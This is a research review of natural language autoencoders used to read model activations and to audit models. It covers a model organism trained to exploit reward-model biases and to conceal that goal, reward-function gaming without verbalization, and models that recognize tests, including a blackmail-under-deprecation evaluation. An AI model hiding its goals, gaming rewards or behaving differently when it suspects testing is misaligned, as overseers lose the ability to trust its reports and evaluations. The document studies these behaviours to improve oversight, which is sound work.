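In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reduced false claims without a fact checker. They first repeated the standard recipe on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the source of the earlier Carthage experiments, Zhang and Turner (2026) had also seen accuracy decline on one model.

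Lek and colleagues then identified information that can't increase the usual reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description says only that it is horizontal, which rules out two of the four possibilities. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. The average would also be 2 without the description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

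In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation:

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here, ε is random noise, and the reconstructor must use the description to separate it from h. For example, if the noisy copy lies midway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), a description of the activation as horizontal lets the reconstructor identify h as (1, 0). The verbalizer's reward depends on how accurately the reconstructor separates h from the noise over a range of noise levels, from mostly noise to mostly activation.

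| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Same, Flow-NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly, standard | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative about the text and contained fewer unsupported claims, though most of their claims were still unsupported. Late in training, the rate of unsupported claims was close to or below its level after the warm start, so part of the benefit is that Flow-NLA avoids the usual rise. Scores for predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification fell for two models and rose for the third.

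It isn't clear why the new reward leads to fewer false claims, since it doesn't check them either. Lek and colleagues also acknowledge that the runs differed in other ways, so they can't attribute the whole effect to the reward.

### Information that no change recovered

Bazzani and Mossing combined the 28 layers, attention pooling and the short phase of fact checking in one improved NLA, which beat the baseline on most of their tests. The separate changes recovered some of the information lost by reading a single layer and, for historical period, a single position. They also made checkable claims more accurate. None of them improved scores for author age or for whether a hint had influenced an answer. Qwen's activations may contain little more of this information than the baseline's descriptions already include, as the flat scores during training had suggested.

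All these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters. A larger model may lose information at different layers, and its verbalizer may produce fewer false claims to begin with, as the Opus 4.6 NLA apparently does. The same changes could then help less, or help with different things.

If the activation lacks the information, a better verbalizer can't supply it. Dingeto therefore proposes training the target model itself. Small linear predictors read its activations during training and try to predict chosen content, such as whether a certain word has appeared. Their error is added to the usual loss with a weight w:

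L = L_language + w · L_predictors

This pushes the model to keep the chosen content readable by a linear probe. On stories built from templates, new NLAs for models trained this way stated the chosen content correctly almost every time. For Pythia-160M, a very small pretrained model, a new verbalizer was right 44–46% of the time if the model had the extra training and almost never if it hadn't. Probes read the same content almost perfectly, so the verbalizer still left much of it out.

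Developers would have to choose the content in advance and know the right answer for each training example. They can do this for words in a text, but they don't know the right answer for whether a model suspects it is being tested or intends to deceive.

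## Editing descriptions and describing differences

There is no ground truth for what a model believes or plans, but researchers can still test a claim about a plan by changing the plan. If a model is described as intending to end a line with "rabbit", changing that intention should change the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run this test by editing the description and using the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector.

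### From an edited sentence to a steering vector

The researchers take a description z, change some of its words to get z′, and pass both texts through the reconstructor. They subtract one result from the other and add the difference to the target model's activation h:

Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

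Subtracting cancels errors that the two reconstructions share. Suppose a verbalizer describes the toy activation at "bank", (1.2, 1.6, 0.6), as a riverbank, and the reconstructor returns (0.9, 1.2, 0), losing the third number. We change "riverbank" to "a bank that lends money", and the reconstructor returns (1.2, −0.9, 0). The difference is (0.3, −2.1, 0). Adding it to the original activation at α = 1 gives about (1.5, −0.5, 0.6), which scores 1.5 for money and 0.5 for river. The third number stays at 0.6 because it is 0 in both reconstructions, and so also in their difference. Replacing the activation with the second reconstruction would have set it to 0.

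### From rabbit to mouse

The first test used the couplet about the man who grabs a carrot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of the activation at the line break, changing every "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then steered Opus 4.6 at that token only. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. One completion read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

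The completions were often worse than the original. Some partly degenerated, so fewer than 80% ended in either word. The researchers put the overall success rate at about half. One completion ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and another added a note that the humour was intentional. The edit evidently didn't give the model a coherent new plan. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may not survive reconstruction intact.

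They also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, rescaled to the original length, but this didn't change Opus 4.6's behaviour. On Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA was for the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning, so the choice of layer probably explains part of the failure on Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 could also have got "rabbit" from information at other layers or positions, or worked out the rhyme again while writing the second line.

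Steering may also have worked better because it can exaggerate the edit. The formula rescales the difference between the two reconstructions, so at a given α the added vector has the same length whether the edit changed the reconstruction a little or a lot. Adding a vector half as long as the activation may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own.

### From rewarded to penalized

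After finding signs of unspoken reasoning about graders in Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a similar case in Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number between 0 and 100, with a system prompt containing a reward function that favored even numbers. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but with it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions of its activations did mention that even numbers were rewarded. They also raised the possibility of an alignment test and presented the choice between odd and even as still open.

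The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the token that closes the reward function. They averaged the vectors from five descriptions, added the result at that token only, and repeated this ten times with new descriptions. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. The model still answered with a number every time, so the steering hadn't simply made it incoherent.

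The behaviour is fragile. Changing the size of the reward dramatically changes how often Opus 4.6 gives even numbers, and small details of the prompt or the numerical computation can do the same. The researchers had trouble reproducing the setup on Anthropic's public API. The comparison with a random vector helps address this fragility, but the experiment tested steering in only one unstable case, so it can't show how reliably edited descriptions would change a stable behaviour.

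### A belief, or new content?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence that the description captured Opus 4.6's latent belief about its situation, and that this belief influenced its choice of number. In the rhyme experiment, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector might only have made that word more likely. This explanation doesn't work for the reward experiment, because the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number.

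Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model may respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The state would still influence the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs. Steering could affect all three in the same way.

The odd answers could have another explanation. Opus 4.6 gives odd numbers whenever nothing rewards even ones, so a vector that only blurred the information about the reward would also produce odd answers. Researchers could test this by asking for any whole number instead of an odd one. The model should give even numbers less often than it does with no reward function if it came to represent them as penalized, and about equally often if the vector only blurred the reward.

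A better test of the two main readings would remove the described state without adding anything. Researchers could delete the claim about the reward from the description, reconstruct both versions, and scale the difference to a vector u of length 1. They would then remove only the part of the activation that lies along u:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

Removing u from the activation has no effect if the activation has nothing in that direction. So if Opus 4.6 goes back to odd numbers after the removal, the activation must already have contained something that affected the choice, and new content can't explain the change. Researchers would need to check that u doesn't mainly point along something all activations share, for example by removing other directions of similar size. They could then ask the steered model which numbers earn a reward. A changed belief should affect that answer too, but a disposition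 to write odd numbers might not.

Even without these tests, the steering results show that the difference between two texts corresponds to a direction that affects the target model's behaviour, although the reconstructor never trained on that behaviour. A low reconstruction error can't show this. It shows only that a text helps to recover an activation, which might be because the text identifies the state without explaining it. But the steering results don't show that the model was using this direction before the intervention, or that the verbalizer named it correctly.

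### Editing a prediction about the next step

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a study of reasoning models, gives more evidence about where such vectors come from. Vitenko trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that often stops to check its work while solving maths problems. The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with one of two fixed texts, which predicted either that the solution would continue or that a sentence such as "Wait, let me double-check that" would follow. He steered the model once, at the end of a paragraph, with α at 0.25, and measured how often its next paragraph began with doubt.

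| Vector added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had the effect its text suggested, wherever the behaviour had room to change. This is better evidence than the reward experiment in one respect, because two edits to the same kind of description pushed behaviour in opposite directions. But the result depends on a small push. At higher strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the effect no longer followed the meaning of the text.

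Vitenko then averaged the continuation edits from 35 points in a single solution and reused the vector on other problems, adding it at almost every paragraph break. On the GSM8K test of school maths, this shortened the model's output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Random vectors of the same strength didn't shorten the output. A prompt asking for concise solutions shortened it by 34.9% with no clear loss of accuracy, which provided much of the benefit without an NLA. On competition problems, where more of the checks may be necessary, the vector method lowered accuracy by 3–7 points across four model sizes.

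The details suggest that the edit introduces new content. Vectors built from different solutions, or from different points in them, were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.93–0.999. Five paraphrases of the continuation text gave vectors with an average similarity of only 0.754. So the vector depended more on the wording of the inserted sentence than on which activations the verbalizer described. All of those activations came from similar moments, though, so more varied ones might have had a larger effect.

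Vitenko points out that he didn't test whether the verbalizer was needed. The reconstructor might produce a similar vector from two hand-written texts, one about checking and one about continuing. The same control would be useful for the reward experiment. If hand-written sentences about rewards and penalties steered Opus 4.6 just as well, that would show that the reconstructor can turn text into useful vectors, but it would provide little evidence about whether the verbalizer had described the activation correctly.

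Comparing descriptions with what the model wrote next, without any steering, gives separate evidence that Vitenko's verbalizer reads something relevant. The verbalizer used the word "Wait" in 43.6% of descriptions from just before a paragraph that began with "Wait", and in 1.7% of those from before an ordinary paragraph.

The meaning of an edit also doesn't reliably predict what its vector will do. When Vitenko averaged the doubt edits in the same way, the vector didn't clearly increase doubt at any strength, but reversing the continuation vector nearly doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs at the lowest strength. The two edits have roughly opposite meanings, but their vectors were almost at right angles. Vitenko suggests that the 35 activations, which all came from just before a doubtful paragraph, may already have contained most of what the doubt edit was meant to add. So if an auditor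 edits a description and sees no effect, the original claim may still be true.

### Adding and subtracting activations

A verbalizer accepts any vector of the right size, even one made by adding and subtracting activations rather than produced by a model. Descriptions of such vectors are useful only if they reflect the arithmetic, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the four released NLAs on word analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". They checked whether the description of the result contained "queen".

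Over 30,176 combinations, descriptions named the target word 80–87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. They mentioned the two added words less often and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. Descriptions that mentioned neither added word named the target even more often, in 91–95% of cases. This suggests that the verbalizer isn't just recognising an added word, such as Baghdad, and then naming something associated with it, such as Iraq. Even when the third word's own activation never led the verbalizer to mention the target, the combination did so 77–82% of the time.

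The results varied much more at the tokens after the word. At the last line break before the assistant's answer, the Llama NLA named the target 87% of the time, while the other three named it 5–23% of the time. The verbalizers can evidently describe combinations they never trained on, at least for isolated words and at positions where the activation clearly represents the word. They may still be inferring some of the answers, since a verbalizer that finds royalty and femininity in a vector could write "queen" even if there were no separate direction for queens.

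### Reusing an NLA on a fine-tuned model

Anthropic's researchers had the impression that their NLAs carry over to related versions of a model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this on 20 fine-tuned versions of each of the four models, with every version trained to hide a secret word. They compared the change in FVE with how far fine-tuning had shifted the activations. A shift of 1 means an activation moved about as far as activations from neutral prompts typically differ from their average.

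| Model | Shift, neutral prompts | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral | Change in FVE, secret-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

For three of the models, the original NLA worked about as well on the fine-tuned versions as on the originals, and sometimes better. The researchers measured every FVE against the original model's variance, so a version whose activations had become more alike could score higher because they were easier to predict, even if the descriptions were no better.

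Llama's NLA lost much more, especially on prompts that asked for the secret word, although its FVE there remained comparable to that of Qwen's NLA on the original Qwen. Qwen's original NLA became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens. An overseer can measure the shift with little compute before reusing an NLA. But the activations moved most on prompts related to the fine-tuning, so an NLA that scores well on ordinary text may still be least accurate on the behaviour that an auditor is looking for.

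### Describing how two models differ

If fine-tuning gave a model a hidden behaviour, some trace of it should appear when we subtract the original model's activation from the new one's on the same prompt:

Δ(x) = h_new(x) − h_original(x)

Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave these differences to the verbalizers, using prompts unrelated to secret words. For most of the fine-tuned models, the description from at least one position included the secret word. Recovery was best at positions before the user's message, in the system prompt or the markers that set up the conversation. The activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor could look for such changes without designing a prompt or having the model write anything. Inside the user's message, recovery was mostly below 30%.

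Some of the successes are less impressive than they look, because the verbalizers tended to mention "book" and "song" whichever model they were describing. For Qwen, "book" appeared in the descriptions of 40% of the differences from models hiding some other word. An auditor with one suspicious model and no others for comparison could easily mistake this tendency for evidence of a hidden word.

The further training on differences, which included a bonus for naming the secret word, raised the rate for Qwen models outside the training set from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The Qwen verbalizer also became less likely to use words about hints, secrets and concealment, by an average of nine percentage points. For an auditor, this loss outweighs the gain, because an auditor would usually care more that a model is hiding something than which word it is hiding.

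The researchers also tested a broader kind of flaw, the general misbehavior that narrow training can cause. They used three versions of Qwen, one trained on risky financial advice, one on bad medical advice and one on advice about extreme sports. An agent had to use one method's output to work out what each version had learned, and a judge graded its answer from 1 to 5.

| Method | Average grade |
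|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Asking both models up to five questions | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens combines patching, the logit lens and steering, and needs no training. The NLA nearly matched it on medical advice, scoring 2.80 against 2.93, and fell furthest behind it on financial advice. There, its descriptions usually began with a genre and a format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned finance only in passing. The agent mistook these repeated labels for the main finding. NLAs learn this labelling style in the warm start, so a different warm start might improve the grades even if the verbalizer extracted no more information from the difference.

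### Labelling the latents of a sparse autoencoder

A latent's direction is another vector that a verbalizer can describe. Lin and Chanin sometimes got reasonable labels this way from the Gemma NLA. The method could avoid some of the arbitrary choices in ordinary labelling, such as which passages to show the labelling model and how to word the question. However, Lin and Chanin haven't tested the labels systematically, so nobody knows how often the labels are right.

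Another experiment used the NLA to score labels that other models had written for latents. Scoring with the reconstructor worked poorly because the vectors it predicted from the labels rarely resembled the latents. Comparing each label with the verbalizer's text worked better, and using only the last paragraph of that text, which describes the token itself, worked slightly better still. The earlier paragraphs describe the context, and a latent has none, so the verbalizer probably has to invent it. Differences between models' activations pose a similar problem because they lack the part that all of a model's activations share, and the verbalizer was trained only on complete activations.

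*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) avoids this mismatch by training a verbalizer specifically for latents. The model receives a latent's direction as a change to its hidden states and learns to reproduce a reference explanation for that latent. Training therefore uses the right kind of vector, but it again requires known answers. If the reference explanations include mistakes, such as the label "names of researchers and scientific authors" on a latent for Italian places, the verbalizer may learn to make similar ones.

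## An audit of a model with a planted goal

In most of the tests so far, researchers looked for a fact they had chosen in advance. But an auditor has to work out what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for, and decide which of many descriptions to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA helps with this whole task, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden goal.

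### The model and its goal

The 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built this model organism. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. The scores contain errors, and a chat model with information about these errors could exploit them. To create a model that does this, the researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring answers lower if they recommend seeing a doctor.

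The researchers continued Haiku's pretraining on invented documents about the biases, such as paper abstracts, company memos and a food blogger's post. The documents attribute the biases to an Oxford study that doesn't exist. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. One of the 47 was a supposed bias against answers admitting that reward-model errors affect a model's behaviour, so exploiting it meant hiding the goal. They also trained the model to resist prompts designed to make it confess.

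The researchers did not reward the model for exploiting the other five biases, so that they could test whether it had learned a goal or just 47 separate habits. It exploited those five as well. It also picked up new biases from news articles in its prompt. After reading that reward models like code blocks, for example, it sometimes added one to an answer about something else. It followed such preferences less often when an article attributed them to another group, such as mathematicians. Versions that never trained on the invented documents behaved this way much less. So we know that this model's knowledge of the biases affects its behaviour, which an auditor would not know about a production model.

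Four human teams then audited the model without knowing about its goal. The three teams with access to the training data found the invented documents, and one of these teams did so with 90 minutes of work by a single researcher. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed after more than 70 researcher-hours. But the model will describe the Oxford study and list all 52 biases if asked about the study by name. The hard part is finding out what to ask about, so a few correct words in a description could be enough to solve the audit.

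### The auditor, its tools and the grading

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the human teams with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier paper. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data, inspect active SAE latents and read NLA descriptions. The researchers varied which of these tools it had. At the end of each run, the agent wrote a report on the root cause of the model's misalignment and the resulting behaviours.

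Both the SAE and the NLA were trained on generic text that didn't include the invented documents, to avoid a problem with the earlier result. The human auditor who succeeded in 90 minutes had used an SAE trained on data containing the documents, and had found a latent for reward-model bias by running the model on a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours. Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and doesn't use the audited model, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The SAE might therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text. It did have some advantages over search, since its latents also responded to recipes with unexpected chocolate, which semantic search usually failed to find.

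Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won if it established that the audited model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, whether by naming the Oxford study, finding the training documents, or citing internal evidence that the model labelled its own behaviour as reward-model bias. The researchers adapted an earlier grader, adding a clause to credit internal evidence because they thought the original gave it too little weight. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them. They then froze the rubric and used the grader on every run.

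### Results for each set of tools

Anthropic reports that without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools. The table also shows how the NLA affected agents that could search the data.

| Training data available | Success without an NLA | Effect of an NLA | Effect of an SAE |
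|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | Raises success to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data | Lower than with pretraining data alone | Raises success | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | High, using search alone | No gain | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful audit without access to the training data, the agent first got the model to show one of its odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then read descriptions across the answer and found some that called the behaviour a case of "known reward model biases". These appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

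Agents did better with less data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is because the agents strongly expected misalignment to come from the later stages of training, so when they had data from those stages, they mostly searched there. With only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. An NLA adds little when a keyword search can find the answer, and the researchers say it was almost a distraction. Real training data may contain no document that states a model's goal, so the result without training data is probably the most relevant to production audits.

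The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen to reward-model bias. An agent that learns of the Oxford study could in principle ask the model for the whole list, but only about one run in seven got that far. Even if each of those runs found ten more behaviours, the average per run would rise by only about one and a half.

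### Where the reward-model concept was lost

The generic SAE had latents for some individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. An SAE can only learn a latent for something that occurs in its training data, and generic text often mentions chocolate but includes no articles about this fictitious study. Only one document in 10,000 was about the biases in the corpus that Marks and colleagues gave their human teams, yet SAEs trained on that corpus learned a latent for reward-model bias. So the model's activations contained the concept even though the generic SAE had no latent for it.

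An NLA can also miss the concept if it reads the wrong layer. The audit's NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on nine prompts, including a request for an omelette recipe and a direct question about hidden goals. As training went on, its descriptions mentioned terms related to reward-model bias more often, apart from an unexplained spike about halfway through. They sometimes named the Oxford study. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Earlier researchers had likewise found SAE latents for reward-model bias near the midpoint but not in later layers. One plausible reason is that the model uses the concept to choose a behaviour, and the later layer mostly represents that choice.

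An auditor reading the later layer would therefore get an accurate description of the model's behaviors but not of the planted goal that causes them. The descriptions wouldn't seem incomplete, since a sentence about chocolate makes sense by itself. A high FVE for that layer wouldn't reveal the omission either.

The researchers knew which layer to use because earlier work had located the concept there. They usually train NLAs for Claude models at two-thirds depth, and an NLA at that layer would probably have missed the root cause. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use, and would have to train NLAs for several layers or use one that reads many layers at once. The 12–15% success rate is therefore probably higher than an auditor could expect on such a model.

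### What the verbalizer already knew

The verbalizer started as a copy of the model organism, so its weights already contained information about the invented study, although its later training data never mentioned the study. It might have recovered only "unexpected chocolate" from an activation and added the reward-model explanation from its own weights. The generic SAE had no such information, so the comparison between the two tools isn't entirely even.

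The results from the later layer are some evidence against this explanation. Those NLAs presumably started with the same knowledge, and they recovered specific biases. If the verbalizer were just recognising chocolate and recalling the study, they should have mentioned reward models too. The NLA mentioned the concept most on the markers that open the assistant's turn, which is also consistent with the concept being in the activations. In the earlier study, two latents for reward-model bias were active on 96% and 91% of these markers, even for ordinary questions.

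A more direct test would be to train a verbalizer from ordinary Haiku 3.5, whose training did not include the study, and apply it to the organism. A verbalizer doesn't always need the hidden knowledge itself. In the secret-word tests by Torrielli and colleagues, the verbalizers came from the original models and still named the words. However, a common word such as "moon" is probably much easier to name than a fictitious study.

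Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLA training draws out knowledge that the audited model already has. An auditor looking for a lead may not need to know whether the knowledge came from the activation or from the verbalizer, since both come from that model. The distinction matters much more if the auditor wants to claim that the model was representing reward-model bias while it wrote a particular recipe.

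### How much the success rate shows

At a success rate of 12–15%, at least 85% of audits failed. Running more audits would help, because ten independent runs would include at least one success 72–80% of the time, compared with at most 26% at a rate of 3%. But someone would still have to recognise a correct report among the ten. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier agent that solved the same game 13% of the time, and 42% of the time when an outer agent combined the findings of many parallel runs. That agent had a different design and relied on both interpretability tools and training-data search, so its 13% isn't comparable with the NLA result.

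The change to the rubric is reasonable, since a report that finds the right cause through activations shouldn't score lower than one that finds it in a document. The new rubric also credited evidence from SAEs, and SAEs still didn't help, so the change can't easily explain the difference between the two tools. But the grader's agreement on the 22 reports doesn't show how accurate it was on others, because the researchers had tuned it on those same reports.

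A larger gap is that auditors score well on this test by believing a description that happens to be true. NLA descriptions often contain false claims, and a win rate on one misaligned model can't measure how often such claims would lead an auditor to accuse a normal model. Auditing ordinary Haiku 3.5 with its own NLA would give an estimate. Without one, we can't say how much a report of a hidden goal should raise an overseer's suspicion.

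The organism may also be unusually easy to audit. Marks and colleagues point out that its training documents explicitly discuss the behaviour behind its goal, whereas a real model's goals may never appear in writing. This probably made the goal easier for the model to put into words. The model could also reveal it when continuing plain text outside a chat. The researchers wrote five prompts that described an assistant behaving strangely and stopped just before giving the reason, and 11.4% of the continuations gave away crucial information about the biases. They already knew the answer when they wrote the prompts, but an agent without an NLA might still do much better than 3% if it tried this approach systematically. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously.

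### Audits of other planted flaws

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a wider range of models. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They gave an agent ordinary chat access plus one tool at a time. The benchmark predates the NLA paper and doesn't include NLAs, but its results provide a baseline for evaluating them. The agent got ten guesses per audit, so its success rates aren't comparable with those from the Haiku audit.

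With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many pieces of plain text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. These texts were much like the prompts that exposed the Haiku organism. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles were among the better tools that read or change activations, but did worse than the best prompting tools.

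Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. Tools that use activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models that were less strongly trained not to confess. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. The Haiku organism learned about its biases from documents, so the NLA's success there may not carry over to flaws that a model learns in other ways.

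Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful tool outputs didn't always lead to successful audits. Agents sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't separate its useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. These problems may partly explain why agents using the NLA usually failed even though its descriptions could name the Oxford study. If so, better agents could raise the success rate without any change to the NLA.

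An informal post, *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, reports a trial of NLA descriptions on these models and on 28 others with no training against confession. A classifier received the descriptions and a list of the possible behaviours, which made its task much easier than an auditor's. With descriptions of the tokens with the worst reconstructions, it scored 0.40 in single-turn conversations on models with no training against confession, 0.31 after the weaker form of this training and zero after the stronger form. Descriptions of randomly chosen tokens worked best overall in these conversations, but their score still fell by 93% after the stronger form. In multi-turn tests, which gave the behaviours more chance to appear, descriptions of the tokens with the worst reconstructions scored 0.08 after the stronger form, about what random guessing among 14 behaviours would give. The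 trial used only five runs per model and did not compare NLAs with other tools. Its verbalizer also presumably came from the original Llama, so it would have lacked the hidden knowledge that the Haiku verbalizer started with.

Methods that compare a model with its earlier version may be strong alternatives to NLAs. An NLA applied to the differences between versions ranked behind two other activation methods in the tests on misaligned Qwen models described earlier. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two versions give to possible next tokens. On a model with the 52 reward-model biases, the tokens that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language involved in one of the biases. "AI" also ranked highly, a clue to what the biases have in common. A developer usually has the earlier version and could run this comparison without training an NLA. But the auditor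 would still have to work out from the tokens that the model is exploiting reward models, which was sometimes explicit in the NLA's text.

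## Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Researchers knew what was wrong with the Haiku organism because they had planted the flaw, but nobody plants evaluation awareness in a production model, so there is no known answer to check a description against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure it in Opus 4.6 by changing things that should raise or lower it and checking whether the descriptions changed in the same direction.

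### How recognising a test can spoil it

Safety tests often put a model in an invented situation where it could do harm. Good behaviour is ambiguous if the model has recognised the test, and there is some evidence that recognising a test makes models behave better. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when remarks about being tested were removed and less common when they were added.

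*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its testing. Suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic notes that the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it might be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Other models seem to be affected less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers.

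Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a language model search a model's reasoning for explicit statements that it is being tested. This method can show awareness falling when it is actually rising. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, yet unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

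When a model says it is being tested, evaluators at least have a warning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. If the model had suspected this without saying so, the evaluator might have issued the assessment.

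Nobody can observe whether a model recognised a given prompt as a test. Asking the model afterwards changes the input, so its answer may reflect a suspicion that the question raised. The prompt's source doesn't settle this either, because a model can treat a benchmark item as an ordinary request, and real users sometimes try jailbreaks to see what happens.

### From 50 descriptions to one verdict

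One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to have it deprecated and that he is having an affair. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus 4.6 decides against blackmail, and its reasoning never mentions that this might be a test. But one description of its activations includes the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", and others contain similar signs of suspicion.

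A transcript chosen for its striking descriptions can't show how common unspoken evaluation awareness is. To measure that, the researchers pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and have the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grader, another language model, then judges whether each description shows evaluation awareness. If any of the 50 does, the transcript counts as showing awareness. A separate grader looks for awareness in what the model wrote.

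The first grader has to distinguish references to a test from descriptions of a task's format or subject, which the researchers found difficult. For a set of coding tasks, "indicates a coding assistant evaluation task" counts as awareness, but a mention of the syntax of Claude's tools does not. The word "evaluation" alone isn't enough, since "careful evaluation of multiple sources" describes ordinary work. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97% of these.

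That figure shows that the grader reads descriptions as the researchers do, but not that the descriptions are accurate. It also applies to single descriptions, whereas a transcript is flagged if any one of its 50 descriptions is. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions that show no evaluation awareness, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of transcripts that show none. The real rate of false alarms must be far lower, because Anthropic reports that the measure flags under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. That would correspond to fewer than about one false alarm in 5,000 descriptions.

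### Three ways to change the model's suspicion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the measure to 16 evaluations from Anthropic's system cards, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For comparison, they also applied it to internal coding sessions, ordinary user traffic, and traffic flagged as harmful or as a jailbreak attempt. The measure flagged 2 of the 50 coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The model voiced awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail evaluation.

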